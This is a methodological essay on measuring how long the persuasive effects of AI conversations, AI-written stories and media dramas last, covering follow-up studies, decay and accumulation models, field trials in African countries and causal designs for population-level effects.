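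Researchers also need to sample prompts. A hundred stories generated from one prompt, such as a request for a sad tale about a kidney patient, show only how well that prompt works. A different prompt might produce a comic story, or one told by the donor. Each participant in the As-If Machine experiments helped to create a different story, so the results don't depend on one unusually effective story, but everyone in the AI group started from the same basic scenario.

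Models may also differ in how they write stories. 404 Media's *AI Fiction Is Easy to Detect Because It’s Stupid and Bad* describes a preprint on more than 50,000 AI-generated stories, by researchers at the University of Maryland and Google DeepMind. They found that GPT models overused dream sequences and that Claude's plots escalated little, although the AI-written stories resembled one another overall. Because of that similarity, researchers may need fewer stories to represent one model. The similarity doesn't show that the models are equally persuasive, and three or four models are too few to estimate how much future ones will vary. Researchers should report results for each model separately and repeat the test on new ones.

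Comparing the lasting effects of AI-written and human-written stories is much harder than finding out whether AI-written stories have a lasting effect at all. Suppose AI-written stories move readers by 10 points and human-written ones by 8, and 40 percent of every story's effect remains after six months. The AI-written stories then have a delayed effect of 4 points, but an advantage of only 0.8 points over the human-written ones. With 100 stories of each kind, a 60 percent return rate and a correlation of 0.8 between baseline and follow-up, researchers would need to recruit about 370 people per group to detect the 4-point effect and about 14,200 per group to detect the 0.8-point difference.

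## How much AI persuasion remains after weeks and months

Most follow-up studies of AI persuasion test conversations in which an AI system argues for a position, rather than stories. Their results can still suggest how quickly the effect of an AI-written story might fade. But people in a conversation state their own view, object and get answers, which readers of a finished story can't do.

### Follow-ups of up to two months

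The first prominent result suggested that AI persuasion might hardly fade. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had Americans who believed a conspiracy theory discuss it with an AI system that argued against it. The study had 2,190 participants and used GPT-4 Turbo, according to Nieman Lab. Belief in the theory fell by about 20 percent on average, equivalent to a drop from 80 to 64 out of 100, and the effect was undiminished two months later. The conversations also weakened belief in conspiracy theories that participants hadn't discussed.

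These are effects on beliefs, which may fade differently from attitudes. Someone who has heard a good factual objection to a theory can keep rejecting the theory as long as they remember the objection, or just the conclusion.

Studies of political attitudes have found much more fading. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments in which UK adults talked with AI systems for an average of nine minutes and rated their agreement with political statements from 0 to 100 before and after. In the first experiment, with 29,560 people, the researchers asked again a month later. For GPT-4o, 36 percent of the immediate effect remained in a set of conversations about ten issues, and 42 percent in a second set about a much wider range. Both remaining effects were clearly different from zero.

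The same experiment included a 200-word persuasive message by GPT-4o, which people read as they would a story. The conversation was 2.9 pp (41 percent) more persuasive than the message, so the message must have moved people by about 7 pp and the conversation by about 10. The 36 and 42 percent that lasted are for conversations, but if the same share of the message's effect lasted, about 3 pp would remain after a month.

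The US election experiment by Lin and colleagues, described earlier, also points to substantial fading. After more than a month, 26 percent of the effect remained when they compared the groups, and 34 percent when they analyzed individual changes. *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, a commentary on the study, cites the figure of about one-third as evidence that the initial shifts were not volatile.

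That figure is less solid than it looks. Lin and colleagues also asked people how they would vote if the election were held that day:

| Effect of the conversation | Immediately | More than a month later |
|---|---|---|
| Pro-Harris AI, on share voting for Harris | 3.1 pp | 3.0 pp (0.4 to 5.5) |
| Pro-Trump AI, on share voting for Trump | 2.2 pp | 0.04 pp (−2.6 to 2.6) |

Each effect compares people who talked with a pro-Harris system to people who talked with a pro-Trump one. Nearly all of the first effect seems to have survived and almost none of the second. The effects of the pro-Harris conversations may have lasted longer, but the intervals overlap so much that chance could easily explain the difference. Immediate effects of 2 or 3 points are too small to give a useful persistence ratio.

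Random error in people's answers can also look like persistence in the analysis of individual changes. Lin and colleagues say that their results are virtually identical without adjusting for people's answers before the conversation. But for the stated likelihood of voting, removing this adjustment raises the slope from 0.39 to 0.55 among Harris supporters and from 0.44 to 0.56 among Trump supporters. If every answer contained the same amount of random error, that error alone would give an unadjusted slope of 0.5. The slopes are therefore poor evidence of how much of the effect survived.

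A small study of moral judgements seems to show an effect that grew over time. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, recruited 53 people through the University of Hong Kong and asked them to rate on a nine-point scale how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting a relative who performs poorly. Each person discussed four of the acts with an AI system that tried to change their rating, and four with a system that kept to non-moral matters. Of the 53 participants, 47 rated the acts again 14 to 16 days later.

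If someone had rated an act above 5, the midpoint of the scale, the persuasive system argued for leniency. These ratings changed as follows:

| | Before | Right after | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acts for which the AI urged leniency | 7.48 | 6.98 | 6.81 |
| Control acts | 5.58 | 5.55 | 5.38 |

Ratings in the first row fell by 0.50 immediately and had fallen by 0.67 after two weeks, but ratings of the control acts also fell. Subtracting that decline leaves an effect of 0.47 both times, or about 6 points on a 100-point scale, so the effect persisted but didn't grow. Where the system urged strictness, ratings continued to rise slightly after the first session, but this further rise was not significant and the result came from only 26 people.

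The design also makes it hard to tell persuasion from regression to the mean. People who give an extreme rating partly by chance tend to give a more moderate one next time, even if nobody has talked to them. The system always argued towards the middle of the scale, so regression would look like persuasion that didn't fade. The control acts started near the middle on average, so we can't use them to estimate the size of this effect. Teng and colleagues say that additional analyses ruled it out, but choosing the direction of each conversation at random would have been safer.

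### Five to ten months later

The longest follow-up comes from the experiments in which Hackenburg and colleagues compared AI systems with human persuaders, who included crowd workers, championship debaters and professional canvassers. In three of these experiments, the participants discussed UK policy proposals by text for a median of 14 minutes, and a control group chatted with an AI system about something non-political. In September 2026, 2,782 of the 4,055 participants rated the same proposals again. For most of them this was about ten months after the conversation, and for the rest about five. These are the effects among the people who returned:

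| | Immediate effect | Delayed effect | 95% interval for the delayed effect | Share left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI systems | 12.9 pp | 1.9 pp | 0.4 to 3.3 | 14% |
| Human persuaders | 7.3 pp | 0.4 pp | −1.1 to 1.9 | 5% |
| AI's advantage | 5.6 pp | 1.5 pp | 0.5 to 2.4 | 27% |

A single 15-minute conversation therefore still had a detectable effect many months later, although most of the effect had gone. Hackenburg and colleagues argue that politeness towards the researchers can't easily explain an effect that lasts this long, which seems right. They hadn't preregistered the follow-up, but they analysed it with the statistical models they had preregistered for the immediate effects, which left less room to choose a favourable result.

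It's less clear that AI persuasion fades more slowly than human persuasion. The interval for the share of the immediate effect that remained runs from about 3 to 26 percent for the AI systems and from below zero to 26 percent for human persuaders. If both had kept 14 percent, the human persuaders' remaining effect would have been 1.0 percentage points and AI's advantage would have been 0.8 points, both of which are within the intervals.

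The AI systems sent replies of about 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took a minute and a half to write about 54. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that this may have left people less opportunity to dispute the AI systems' claims, and that attitudes formed with less scrutiny are supposed to be less durable. They found no sign that the attitude change caused by the AI systems faded faster. The elaboration likelihood model similarly predicts less durable attitudes in readers absorbed in a story, so this result gives some reason to doubt that the effects of stories must fade quickly because readers argue with them less. But being absorbed in a story is different from receiving many claims at once, and nobody has tested the prediction for both.

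A fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked with an AI system or a canvasser and then decided how much of a £1 bonus to give to Save the Children. The AI system raised donations by 21.3 pp of the bonus compared with a control conversation, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6 pp. About four and a half months later, participants received another £1 and decided again how much to give. Neither effect was detectable by then, and the gap between AI and canvassers was 1.4 pp (−2.2 to 5.0).

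This doesn't show that effects on behaviour disappear faster than effects on attitudes. If the AI system's effect on donations had also shrunk to 14 percent of its initial size, about 3 pp would have remained. The follow-up would probably have missed an effect that small, because the immediate estimate had a standard error of about 2.4 pp with the full sample, and the follow-up estimate can hardly have been more precise.

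### Does fading slow down?

The simplest assumption about fading is that the same proportion of whatever is left survives each month. About 39 percent of GPT-4o's effect remained after one month in the 2025 experiment, taking the midpoint of the two results. At a constant rate, the share left after ten months would be

0.39¹⁰ = 0.00008

If the effect had kept shrinking at the monthly rate found in the 2025 experiment, 12.9 percentage points would have fallen to 0.1 points after five months and 0.001 points after ten. The September 2026 follow-up found 1.9 points, and the lower end of its interval, 0.4 points, is well above both predictions. A constant rate that leaves 14 percent of the effect after ten months would leave 82 percent after one month, about twice what the 2025 experiment found.

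So either fading slows down over time or the effects in the two studies faded at different speeds. Slowing is quite plausible, since it can happen just because people differ in how long they stay persuaded. Suppose one in seven of the people who change their mind does so for good, and the rest drift back within a couple of months. The average effect then falls quickly at first and hardly at all later.

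If fading does slow, the two results still leave its course open. Two of the curves in this table fit both results exactly, and the constant rate fits only the first:

| Share of the effect left after | 1 month | 2 months | 5 months | 10 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 39% | 15% | 0.9% | 0.01% | 0% |
| Fading towards a permanent remainder | 39% | 21% | 14% | 14% | 14% |
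| Fading that keeps slowing but never stops | 39% | 29% | 19% | 14% | 9% |

The second row follows the formula 0.14 + 0.86 × 0.29ᵗ and the third follows (1 + t/0.157)^−0.471, where t is the number of months. The difference matters most for people who have many such conversations, because under the second formula 14% of each conversation's initial effect is permanent, and these remainders add up.

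The studies also differed in ways that could each have made the later effect more durable. In 2025 the researchers gave GPT-4o one of eight persuasion strategies at random, while in the later experiments they told GPT-4o and newer models, such as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to concentrate on facts. The later conversations were longer and were about proposals that debaters had picked because they expected to argue for them persuasively. The conspiracy experiment is another reason not to fit one curve to all the studies. Under either slowing curve, at most 29 percent of the effect would remain after two months, but Costello and colleagues found no decline.

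A single experiment could settle this if it used the same kind of conversation throughout and randomly assigned people to a follow-up after one, two, five or ten months. The two-month group would be the most useful for telling the two slowing curves apart, because they predict remaining effects of 2.7 and 3.8 pp at that point. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 between baseline and follow-up, distinguishing between those predictions would take about 3,500 people in each of the treated and control groups.

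Hackenburg and colleagues could run two cheaper checks with people who have already taken part. They could compare the participants they re-surveyed after about five months with those they re-surveyed after about ten, although the first group came from a separate experiment in which the human persuaders were canvassers. They could also re-survey the participants from the 2025 study. Some of those conversations took place in December 2024, so a survey now would measure how much of the persuasion remains after almost two years.

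### Conversations that told stories

The closest evidence on stories comes from *Durable attitude change using active processing* (Sheen, 2025), a master's thesis at the University of Waterloo. Americans talked with GPT-3.5 about whether people should be allowed to buy and sell kidneys. The system argued for legal kidney markets in one of four ways, chosen at random: it appealed to the overall good (utilitarian), to rights and duties (deontological) or to compassion (emotional), or it told a story (narrative). A control group wrote a paragraph explaining their own view.

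These stories were very short because Sheen limited each message to 100 words. In one, Leila, a young woman in a mountain village, has had kidney failure for years. A passing traveller offers to sell her a kidney, but the law forbids it and he leaves. The system follows the story with the claim that legal kidney markets could have saved her. Participants replied three times, and the exchange took about four minutes. The treatment therefore combined story and argument in a conversation, which is a very different experience from reading a novel or even a ten-page story.

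Participants answered the same question on a nine-point scale before the conversation, right after it, and one, seven and eighteen weeks later. Of the 632 people in the initial sample, 499 answered after one week, 449 after seven and 350 after eighteen. The table shows how far each group had moved from its starting point. The changes are in standard deviations of the individual changes, so they aren't comparable with the standardised effects in earlier sections:

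| Type of message | Right after | 1 week | 7 weeks | 18 weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrative | 0.52 | 0.34 | 0.22 | 0.24 |
| Utilitarian | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Deontological | 0.28 | 0.27 | 0.14 | 0.08 |
| Emotional | 0.23 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.07 |
| Control | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.02 |

Sheen reports that only narrative arguments were still effective at seven weeks, and only the narrative group's change was statistically significant at that point (p = 0.045). But the utilitarian group's change was almost as large (p = 0.08), and by eighteen weeks it was slightly larger, though neither change was then significant. A difference of 0.03 at seven weeks, with fewer than 90 people in each group, is no evidence that the effects of narrative arguments last longer than those of utilitarian ones.

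The number of tests is also a problem. Sheen tested five groups on four dates, for a total of 20 comparisons with the starting point. Even if none of the four kinds of argument still had an effect at seven weeks, there would be about a 19 percent chance that at least one looked significant. A standard correction for four tests would require a p-value below 0.0125.

These tests compare each group with its own earlier attitudes, and the comparison with the control group gives weaker evidence of lasting change. The groups that talked with the AI system, combined, had changed significantly more than the control group right after the conversation and after one week, but the difference was no longer significant at seven and eighteen weeks (p = 0.20 and 0.15). At those two later dates, the amount of change also did not differ significantly among the five groups.

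The effect may well have lasted, but the later comparisons were too imprecise to be sure. After eighteen weeks, people who had talked with the AI system were 0.32 points more favourable than at the start, and the control group was 0.04 points less favourable. The difference of 0.36 points is about 60 percent of the average immediate change in the AI groups, but its 95 percent interval runs from roughly −0.1 to 0.9, so the effect could have disappeared or not faded at all. Sheen notes that dropout seemed to depend on people's initial view of kidney markets, and suggests that this made the effects look smaller than they were.

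A second experiment tested whether lasting change would appear with other messages and on another topic. It used GPT-4o, included no narrative arguments and followed people for only one week. GPT-4o talked about either kidney markets or free trade, and told participants that their own party favoured the policy or that the opposing party was against it. The experiment started with 867 participants, of whom 678 remained a week later. Over that week, the difference in support for the policy between people who received the messages and the control group fell from 0.36 standard deviations to 0.13, which was not statistically significant. Sheen describes the messages as persuasive in the long term because the people who received them were still more favourable than before, but the control group had also become somewhat more favourable by then.

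A week after the conversation, Sheen asked participants how vividly they remembered it and had them write down an argument from it. People with more vivid memories had changed their attitudes slightly more (a correlation of 0.12), but those who remembered the arguments more accurately had not. If stories leave vivid memories, those memories could help the stories' effects last even when readers forget the details. But the correlation accounts for only about 1.4 percent of the variation in attitude change, and a conversation may be more memorable because it changed someone's mind.

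Sheen attributes lasting change to the active thinking that a conversation requires. If so, the effect of a story that people only read should fade faster. Neither experiment included a group that read the same messages without replying, so neither can test this.

Other studies give little reason to expect an advantage for stories immediately after a conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, human persuaders said that in 71 percent of their conversations they had relied more on stories, the other person's values, or open questions and listening than on facts. These conversations were no more persuasive than the fact-based ones. However, the persuaders chose their own approach, and the comparison groups stories with two quite different techniques.

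The 2025 experiments are a better test because Hackenburg and colleagues randomly assigned the AI systems one of eight strategies, including storytelling. Telling the system to focus on facts and evidence worked best, with an average effect of 10.6 pp, compared with 8.3 pp for simply telling it to be persuasive. The next-best strategy was 1.4 pp better than that simple instruction, so storytelling's average effect was at most about 9.7 pp.

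Both comparisons concern immediate effects, so neither contradicts the idea that the effects of stories last longer. Sheen also found no immediate advantage for narrative and emotional arguments over the other two kinds. To match facts later, storytelling would need a persistence ratio at least 1.1 times as high, for example 43 percent after a month if facts kept 39 percent. Researchers could test for this difference by re-surveying people whose AI system had been randomly instructed to use either storytelling or facts. They would need thousands of people for each instruction, because the remaining effects would probably differ by only a point or two.

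## How repeated exposure is measured

The follow-up studies of AI conversations measured how much of a single session's effect remained. Someone who reads a short AI-written story every evening, or follows a television serial for years, gets hundreds of exposures, and their combined effect is hard to predict from the effect of one. The hundredth story may have no effect because the reader already knows the message, or it may have more effect than the first because the reader has grown fond of the characters.

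### A simple model of accumulation

In the earlier example of weekly stories, the total effect levelled off because a fixed share of it survived from one story to the next. The same reasoning gives a general formula for the limit. If each story adds e points to a reader's attitude and a share r survives until the next one, then just after a story

new total = e + r × previous total

At the limit the two totals are equal, so

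total = e / (1 − r)

If each story shifts attitudes by 2 points and 40 percent of that shift remains after a month, the total effect of monthly stories levels off at 2/(1 − 0.4), or about 3.3 points. For weekly stories, counting a month as four weeks, the share that remains after a week is the fourth root of 0.4, or about 0.795. The total then levels off at 2/(1 − 0.795), or about 9.8 points.

These totals apply just after a story. Just before the next one, the effect has fallen to 1.3 points for monthly readers and 7.8 for weekly ones, so survey timing matters a lot when stories are far apart. In both cases, the total comes within about 6 percent of its limit after three months.

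The limit depends heavily on how much survives. This table keeps the effect of each story at 2 points:

| Share surviving a month | Monthly stories | Weekly stories | Daily stories |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.5 points | 6.0 points | 36 points |
| 40% | 3.3 points | 9.8 points | 62 points |
| 60% | 5.0 points | 16.7 points | 111 points |

The model fails in the last column, where it predicts a shift of 111 points on a 100-point scale. It assumes no saturation, meaning that a story adds as much for a reader who has already read fifty as for a new one. It also assumes that all stories are equally persuasive, that nobody reads stories on the other side, and that the effect always fades at the same rate.

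The model's totals could be too low because it assumes that each story's effect fades completely. If 10 percent of each 2-point effect were permanent, a year of weekly stories would add 0.1 × 2 × 52 = 10.4 points to the temporary effect.

### Assigning the number of stories

The most direct test is to randomly assign the number of stories that people read. Say five groups all read one story a week for twelve weeks. Some of the stories are about organ donation and the rest are control stories, so every group spends the same time reading. With weekly stories that each add 2 points, and 40 percent surviving a month, the model predicts these effects just after the last story:

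| Weeks with a donation story | Predicted effect |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.9 points |
| 5 to 8 | 2.3 points |
| 9 to 12 | 5.9 points |
| 1 to 12 | 9.1 points |

The three groups that read four donation stories differ only in when they read them, so comparing these groups measures how much the effect fades. If effects add up, the group that reads twelve stories should show an effect of 9.1 points, the sum of the other three groups' effects. A much smaller effect would suggest saturation, and a larger one would suggest that the stories reinforce one another.

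The test requires a large sample because it combines the averages of all five groups. With a standard deviation of 25 points and a correlation of 0.8 between baseline and final attitudes, researchers would need about 1,470 people per group for an 80 percent chance of detecting that the total is 6 points rather than 9.1.

Small changes to this trial would test the other assumptions. Shuffling the order of the donation stories for each reader would show whether some stories are stronger than others. Following everyone for six months after the last story would show whether the effect of twelve stories fades more slowly than the effect of four.

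Researchers could test the effect of opposing stories by replacing some control stories with stories that make donation look dangerous. If a reader gets stories for and against donation in alternate months, the model predicts that the effect will swing between 1.4 points in favour and 1.4 against. In practice, readers might learn to dispute both kinds of story, which would shrink the swings.

Researchers should compare people by the number of stories they were assigned, even if many didn't finish them. People who like the message are more likely to keep reading. In a study with twelve stories promoting donation, for example, those who finished all twelve would probably be more favourable to donation even if the stories had no effect.

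Carrillo and colleagues' study of weekly AI conversations comes close to such a trial, but every participant was scheduled to have four persuasive conversations. Giving some participants one persuasive conversation and three neutral ones would have shown how much the other three persuasive conversations added.

### A year of radio drama in Rwanda

Field trials usually compare a whole serial with a control serial, which measures the total effect of the episodes but not how that effect built up from episode to episode. In *Reducing Intergroup Prejudice and Conflict Using the Media*, Paluck (2009) tested a full year of *New Dawn*, a Rwandan radio soap opera about two fictional communities whose conflict parallels the one between Hutus and Tutsis that led to the 1994 genocide.

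Paluck grouped twelve communities into six matched pairs. In each pair, one community, chosen at random, heard *New Dawn* and the other heard a soap opera about health and AIDS. Every month for a year, research assistants visited each community and played four 20-minute episodes to a group of about 40 people, for a total of 48 episodes, or 16 hours. The second soap opera was a necessary control because meeting the neighbours for drinks every month could increase trust by itself.

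At the end of the year, *New Dawn* had not changed listeners' beliefs as its writers intended. Listeners were no more likely than the control group to think that mass violence builds up gradually, or that bystanders share responsibility for it. They were slightly less likely to believe that traumatised people can recover. But they were more likely to say that people should speak up when they disagree and talk about painful experiences. Someone who would otherwise have had a 50 percent chance of telling their children to marry within their own group had about a 40 percent chance after hearing *New Dawn*.

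Paluck concludes that the drama changed perceived social norms, meaning what people think others do or should do, more than personal beliefs. The questions make this contrast less clear, because several of the "norms" are personal judgements, such as that it is naive to trust people. The statement that most clearly describes other people's behaviour, "There is mistrust in my community", got about the same level of agreement in both groups. Some of the beliefs also had little room to change. On the gradual build-up of violence, the average answer was already 3.62 out of 4. Other beliefs had more room and still didn't change, so a safer conclusion is that the drama changed some views about how people should behave, but not people's explanations of violence and trauma. Most listeners had lived through the genocide and had their own explanations.

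Later research doesn't show that stories generally change norms. Rahmani and colleagues found only eight studies that measured perceived norms. The average effect was 0.06 standard deviations, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.30.

Paluck also observed behaviour when participants thought the study was over. At a farewell party, the researchers gave each community a stereo and a set of cassettes, and discreetly recorded the discussion about who should look after them. Somebody usually proposed the local authority. Across the six control communities, only one person raised a different view, compared with seven in the *New Dawn* communities. The counts were the same for comments about the group's ability to cooperate.

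These differences are striking, but they come from only six pairs. The *New Dawn* community had more dissent in four pairs and the same amount in the other two. If the drama had no effect, all four differences would still point the same way one time in eight. When comments about cooperation are added to the dissenting views, the *New Dawn* community has the higher count in all six pairs. All six would point the same way, in either direction, about 3 percent of the time by chance. The evidence that behaviour changed is therefore reasonable but not strong.

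There were no measurements at three or six months, or after the visits stopped. The first ten episodes could have produced the whole effect, or it could have grown throughout the year.

### From an invitation to an effect of watching

Researchers often can't control who watches a serial, particularly one that is already on television. But they can randomly encourage some people to watch it, with reminders or a free subscription, and then calculate

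effect of watching = effect of encouragement / difference in the share who watch

Suppose 60 percent of people encouraged to watch a hospital drama about transplants do so, as do 20 percent of those not encouraged. If the encouraged group ends up 2 points more favourable to donation, the effect of watching is 2/(0.6 − 0.2) = 5 points. This estimate applies to people who watch because of the encouragement, not to fans who would have watched anyway. It assumes that the encouragement doesn't put anyone off watching, and that it changes attitudes only by getting people to watch. A reminder that mentions the shortage of donors might violate the second assumption by changing attitudes directly.

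The division also multiplies the standard error by 2.5 in this example, so the trial needs about six times as many people as one in which everyone follows their assignment. Partial viewing can also make the formula overstate the effect of watching. If researchers count only people who saw at least half of the episodes as viewers, but the reminders also led others to watch two or three, the formula divides the effect of those episodes among too few people.

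Banerjee, La Ferrara and Orozco-Olvera ran a trial in Nigeria that shows how the calculation works (*The Entertaining Way to Behavioral Change*, 2019). They invited about 5,000 people aged 18 to 25, in 80 urban and suburban locations, to two film screenings a week apart. In 54 locations, the screenings showed eight 22-minute episodes of *MTV Shuga*, a television drama about young people, sex and HIV. In the other 26, they showed *Gidi Up*, a similar Nigerian series without educational content.

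In the *Shuga* locations, 77 percent of those invited came to at least one screening. About eight months later, the invitation had improved attitudes towards people with HIV by 0.10 standard deviations, so the effect among those who came was about

0.10 / 0.77 = 0.13 standard deviations

About 6 percent of the control group had meanwhile seen *Shuga* on television. Subtracting that 6 percent from the 77 percent raises the estimate slightly, to 0.14.

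The trial also found changes in behaviour. Participants could visit a health camp and get a voucher for a free HIV test. The share who used it was about twice as high in the *Shuga* group as in the control group, a difference of 3.1 percentage points. Chlamydia infections among women were 55 percent lower, although the drama had no detectable effect on condom use. These results come from voucher records and laboratory tests, but cover only the 77 percent of participants who visited the camps.

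We can't tell from the same trial how much the second screening added, because people chose whether to come back. Of the people invited, 49 percent came to both screenings and 29 percent came to only one. Those who enjoyed the first screening or already worried about HIV may have been more likely to return. People attended 1.28 screenings on average, which would make the effect 0.10/1.28 = 0.08 standard deviations per screening. That figure is correct only if the second screening added as much as the first.

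Banerjee and colleagues also tested whether other people's reactions strengthened the drama's effect. In half of the *Shuga* locations, the audience also saw interviews and statistics about how young people elsewhere had responded to it. Separately, a random half of the *Shuga* participants could bring up to two friends. Neither made a detectable difference to attitudes or behaviour. Only 47 percent of those who could bring a friend did, so actually bringing one could have about twice the effect of the offer, and the study could more easily have missed it.

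The Nigerian results give less support than the Rwandan ones to the idea that drama works through social norms. Banerjee and colleagues suggest this may be because people make decisions about sex and HIV tests in private. Dissent at a village meeting is public, so expectations about the neighbours probably matter more there.

### Why researchers assign whole villages

When viewers discuss a serial with people in the control group, its effect looks smaller, and a long serial leaves months for these conversations. In a study in Rwanda, participants spent an estimated 63 percent of the time after each session discussing the programme, and some talked about it with people outside the study. Researchers therefore often give everyone in a village or town the same serial and leave some distance between the places they compare.

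This takes more participants, since neighbours resemble one another. If each place provides m participants, the sample is worth only

number of participants / (1 + (m − 1) × c)

independent people, where c is the correlation between the attitudes of two people from the same place. With a correlation of 0.05, 480 people in 12 places are worth about 163 independent people. The same number spread over 48 places is worth about 331. It usually helps more to add villages than to interview more people in each one.

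The Ugandan film festival study, *Countering Violence Against Women by Encouraging Disclosure* (Green, Wilke and Cooper, 2020), also assigned whole villages. Its three videos about violence against women were each between four and a half and eight minutes long. An earlier pilot, which portrayed the violence as illegal and wrong, had failed to change attitudes two months later. The new videos focused on reporting violence. In the first village shown, neighbours and relatives keep quiet and a woman dies. In another, a woman tells her parents, they involve the local women's counsellor, and the couple's relationship improves.

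Interviewers asked festival-goers what they would do if a husband had severely beaten their cousin. The table shows how much the videos increased the average willingness to report it to four kinds of people, such as the victim's parents or the police:

| | After two months | After eight months |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 8.5 points (standard error 3.0) | 12.6 points (3.5) |
| Men | 2.0 points (1.9) | 4.3 points (2.5) |

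The effect among women didn't fade, but there is no good evidence that it grew. The increase of 4.1 points has a standard error of about 4.6 if the errors at the two dates are independent. The drop in violence mentioned earlier was about 5 percentage points in the share of households where women experienced violence over six months.

General attitudes to the violence barely changed, perhaps because three short videos aren't enough to shift deeply rooted views. Green and colleagues point out that successful campaigns tended to be intensive and involve the whole community. But those campaigns also included meetings and local organisers, so their success doesn't show that more videos would have worked. The festival ran for six weekends, but people chose how many to attend, so, like the Nigerian trial, it can't show the effect of extra screenings.

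*A Radio Drama's Effects on Attitudes Toward Early and Forced Marriage* (Green 2022) reports a later trial in Tanzania in which the effects did fade. Researchers interviewed 1,200 villagers and invited them to hear a two-hour drama, with random assignment by village, and 83 percent came. Two weeks later, the drama had clearly changed attitudes to forced marriage and to gender equality in general. After another 15 months the effects were smaller, but researchers could still detect some change in attitudes to forced marriage. Attrition is unlikely to explain the decline, because 97 percent of participants answered the last survey.

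The same research group has used single radio dramas on other topics. Green, Groves and Manda (2021), in *A Radio Drama's Effects on HIV Attitudes and Policy Priorities*, questioned villagers two weeks after a drama about HIV. Rahmani, Emmanuel and colleagues (2024), in *Radio Dramas Can Build Political Support for Environmental Protection*, assigned 1,360 people from 34 villages to attend either an environmental drama or a placebo. Such trials can estimate the effect of one drama and how much of it lasts, but not the effect of hearing several. Researchers could measure that by returning after a few months to play another drama in a random half of the villages.

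The amounts of exposure in the main field trials differed enormously:

| Country | Exposure | Last measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Rwanda | 48 episodes over a year, 16 hours | At the end of the year |
| Nigeria | 8 episodes on two weekends, about 3 hours | About 8 months later |
| Uganda | 3 videos during a six-weekend festival, 14 to 24 minutes | 8 months later |
| Tanzania (forced marriage) | 1 drama, 2 hours | More than 15 months later |

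None of the four trials randomly varied the number of episodes, and comparing them doesn't show whether more hours produce more change. Three hours of *Shuga* changed beliefs about HIV, while 16 hours of *New Dawn*, the longest exposure, left beliefs about violence much as they were. The two trials also differed in country, topic and questions, and most Rwandans had personal experience of the genocide, while few Nigerians had comparable experience of HIV.

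### What years of television can show

Cultivation research, which compares heavy and light television viewers, covers much longer exposure than any of these trials. A First Look, a communication theory textbook, gives a typical result in which heavy viewers think about 5 percent of people work in law enforcement, while light viewers say 1 percent. Heavy viewers are also more suspicious of other people's motives. George Gerbner, who developed cultivation theory with colleagues, called this the mean world syndrome.

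The average relationship between exposure and attitudes is weak. *Two Decades of Cultivation Research*, a meta-analysis by Morgan and Shanahan, found an average of 0.09. *Cultivation and social media* (Hermann, Morgan and Shanahan, 2023) found 0.123 for social media use across 66 samples. If 0.09 is treated as a correlation, people whose viewing is one standard deviation above average would score about 2 points above average on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25.

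Other differences between heavy and light viewers could fully account for a correlation of that size. For example, people in dangerous neighbourhoods may stay indoors more in the evening, and so watch more television, and they also have good reason to fear crime. Suppose television has no effect at all, and half of the population lives in dangerous neighbourhoods:

| Neighbourhood | Share who are heavy viewers | Average fear of crime (0–100) |
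|---|---|---|
| Dangerous | 70% | 60 |
| Safe | 30% | 40 |

Heavy viewers then average 0.7 × 60 + 0.3 × 40 = 54 points, and light viewers average 46. With a standard deviation of 25, this 8-point gap gives a correlation of about 0.16, larger than either meta-analysis found. Researchers can adjust for the neighbourhood if they have measured it, but not for differences they haven't thought of. Fearful people may also choose to watch more crime dramas, which would reverse cause and effect. Hermann and colleagues found stronger relationships for specific kinds of content than for general social media use. That could mean the content matters, but it would also happen if people chose content that matched their views.

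The same comparison can also understate the effect of television, because light viewers have seen plenty of it too. In the model with 2 points per story and 40 percent of the effect remaining after a month, suppose light viewers see one crime story a week and heavy viewers see two. Their totals level off at 9.8 and 18.5 points. The 8.7-point gap is less than half of the real effect on heavy viewers. A small correlation is therefore compatible with either no effect or a large effect that nearly everyone shares.

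A First Look also criticises the field for lacking longitudinal studies, which follow the same people over time. Such studies would show whether heavy viewing comes before fear or after it, but a rise in local crime could still increase both. A better test would be to pay a random group to replace crime dramas with something else for a year. But if friends and neighbours kept watching, the group would still hear about the programmes, and the trial would miss part of the programmes' effect.

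A natural experiment can change what a whole area is able to hear. *The Effects of Independent Local Radio on Tanzanian Public Opinion* (Green, Groves and colleagues, 2023) used a sudden increase in the range of a radio station's signal. People who gained access could hear the station month after month, at home and with their neighbours. Because the new signal carried everything the station broadcast, the study can't isolate the effect of one story, or even of stories in general.

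## Measuring the effect of a story on a whole population

Nobody randomly assigns audiences to a film on general release or an app with millions of users, so researchers have to use differences in exposure that somebody else created. They usually compare whole places, so their results include any influence viewers have on their neighbours. But people who never saw the film dilute the average effect.

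### Comparing changes between places

Say a film about a kidney patient plays in Northtown but not in Southtown. The table shows new organ donor registrations per 10,000 residents:

| | Month before | Month after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Northtown (film) | 40 | 58 | 18 |
| Southtown (no film) | 30 | 36 | 6 |

Comparing the towns after the film gives a difference of 22, but Northtown already had more registrations. Looking at Northtown alone gives a rise of 18, but registrations also rose in Southtown, perhaps because of a national campaign. A difference-in-differences estimate subtracts one change from the other:

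(58 − 40) − (36 − 30) = 12

This is the effect of the film if registrations would have risen equally in both towns without it, an assumption known as parallel trends. If Northtown had just opened a transplant clinic that would have added 10 registrations anyway, the film added only 2. Researchers can check whether registrations in the two towns rose and fell together in earlier months, which makes the assumption more believable but doesn't prove it. They also need many towns, because a single local event could distort a comparison of two.

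Releasing a film in different towns on different dates helps researchers measure its effect, but their estimates can be wrong if they use a town that already has the film as the comparison, because the effect there may still be changing. Suppose Northtown gets the film a year before Southtown, and its effect grows from 10 registrations in the first year to 20 in the second. Southtown's registrations also rise by 10 when the film arrives. Both towns have risen by 10 that year, so using Northtown as the comparison gives an effect of zero. If the effect in Northtown had instead faded from 10 to 4, the same calculation would give 16, because Northtown's registrations would have fallen by 6. Researchers avoid this error by comparing each town only with places that haven't had the film yet or never get it.

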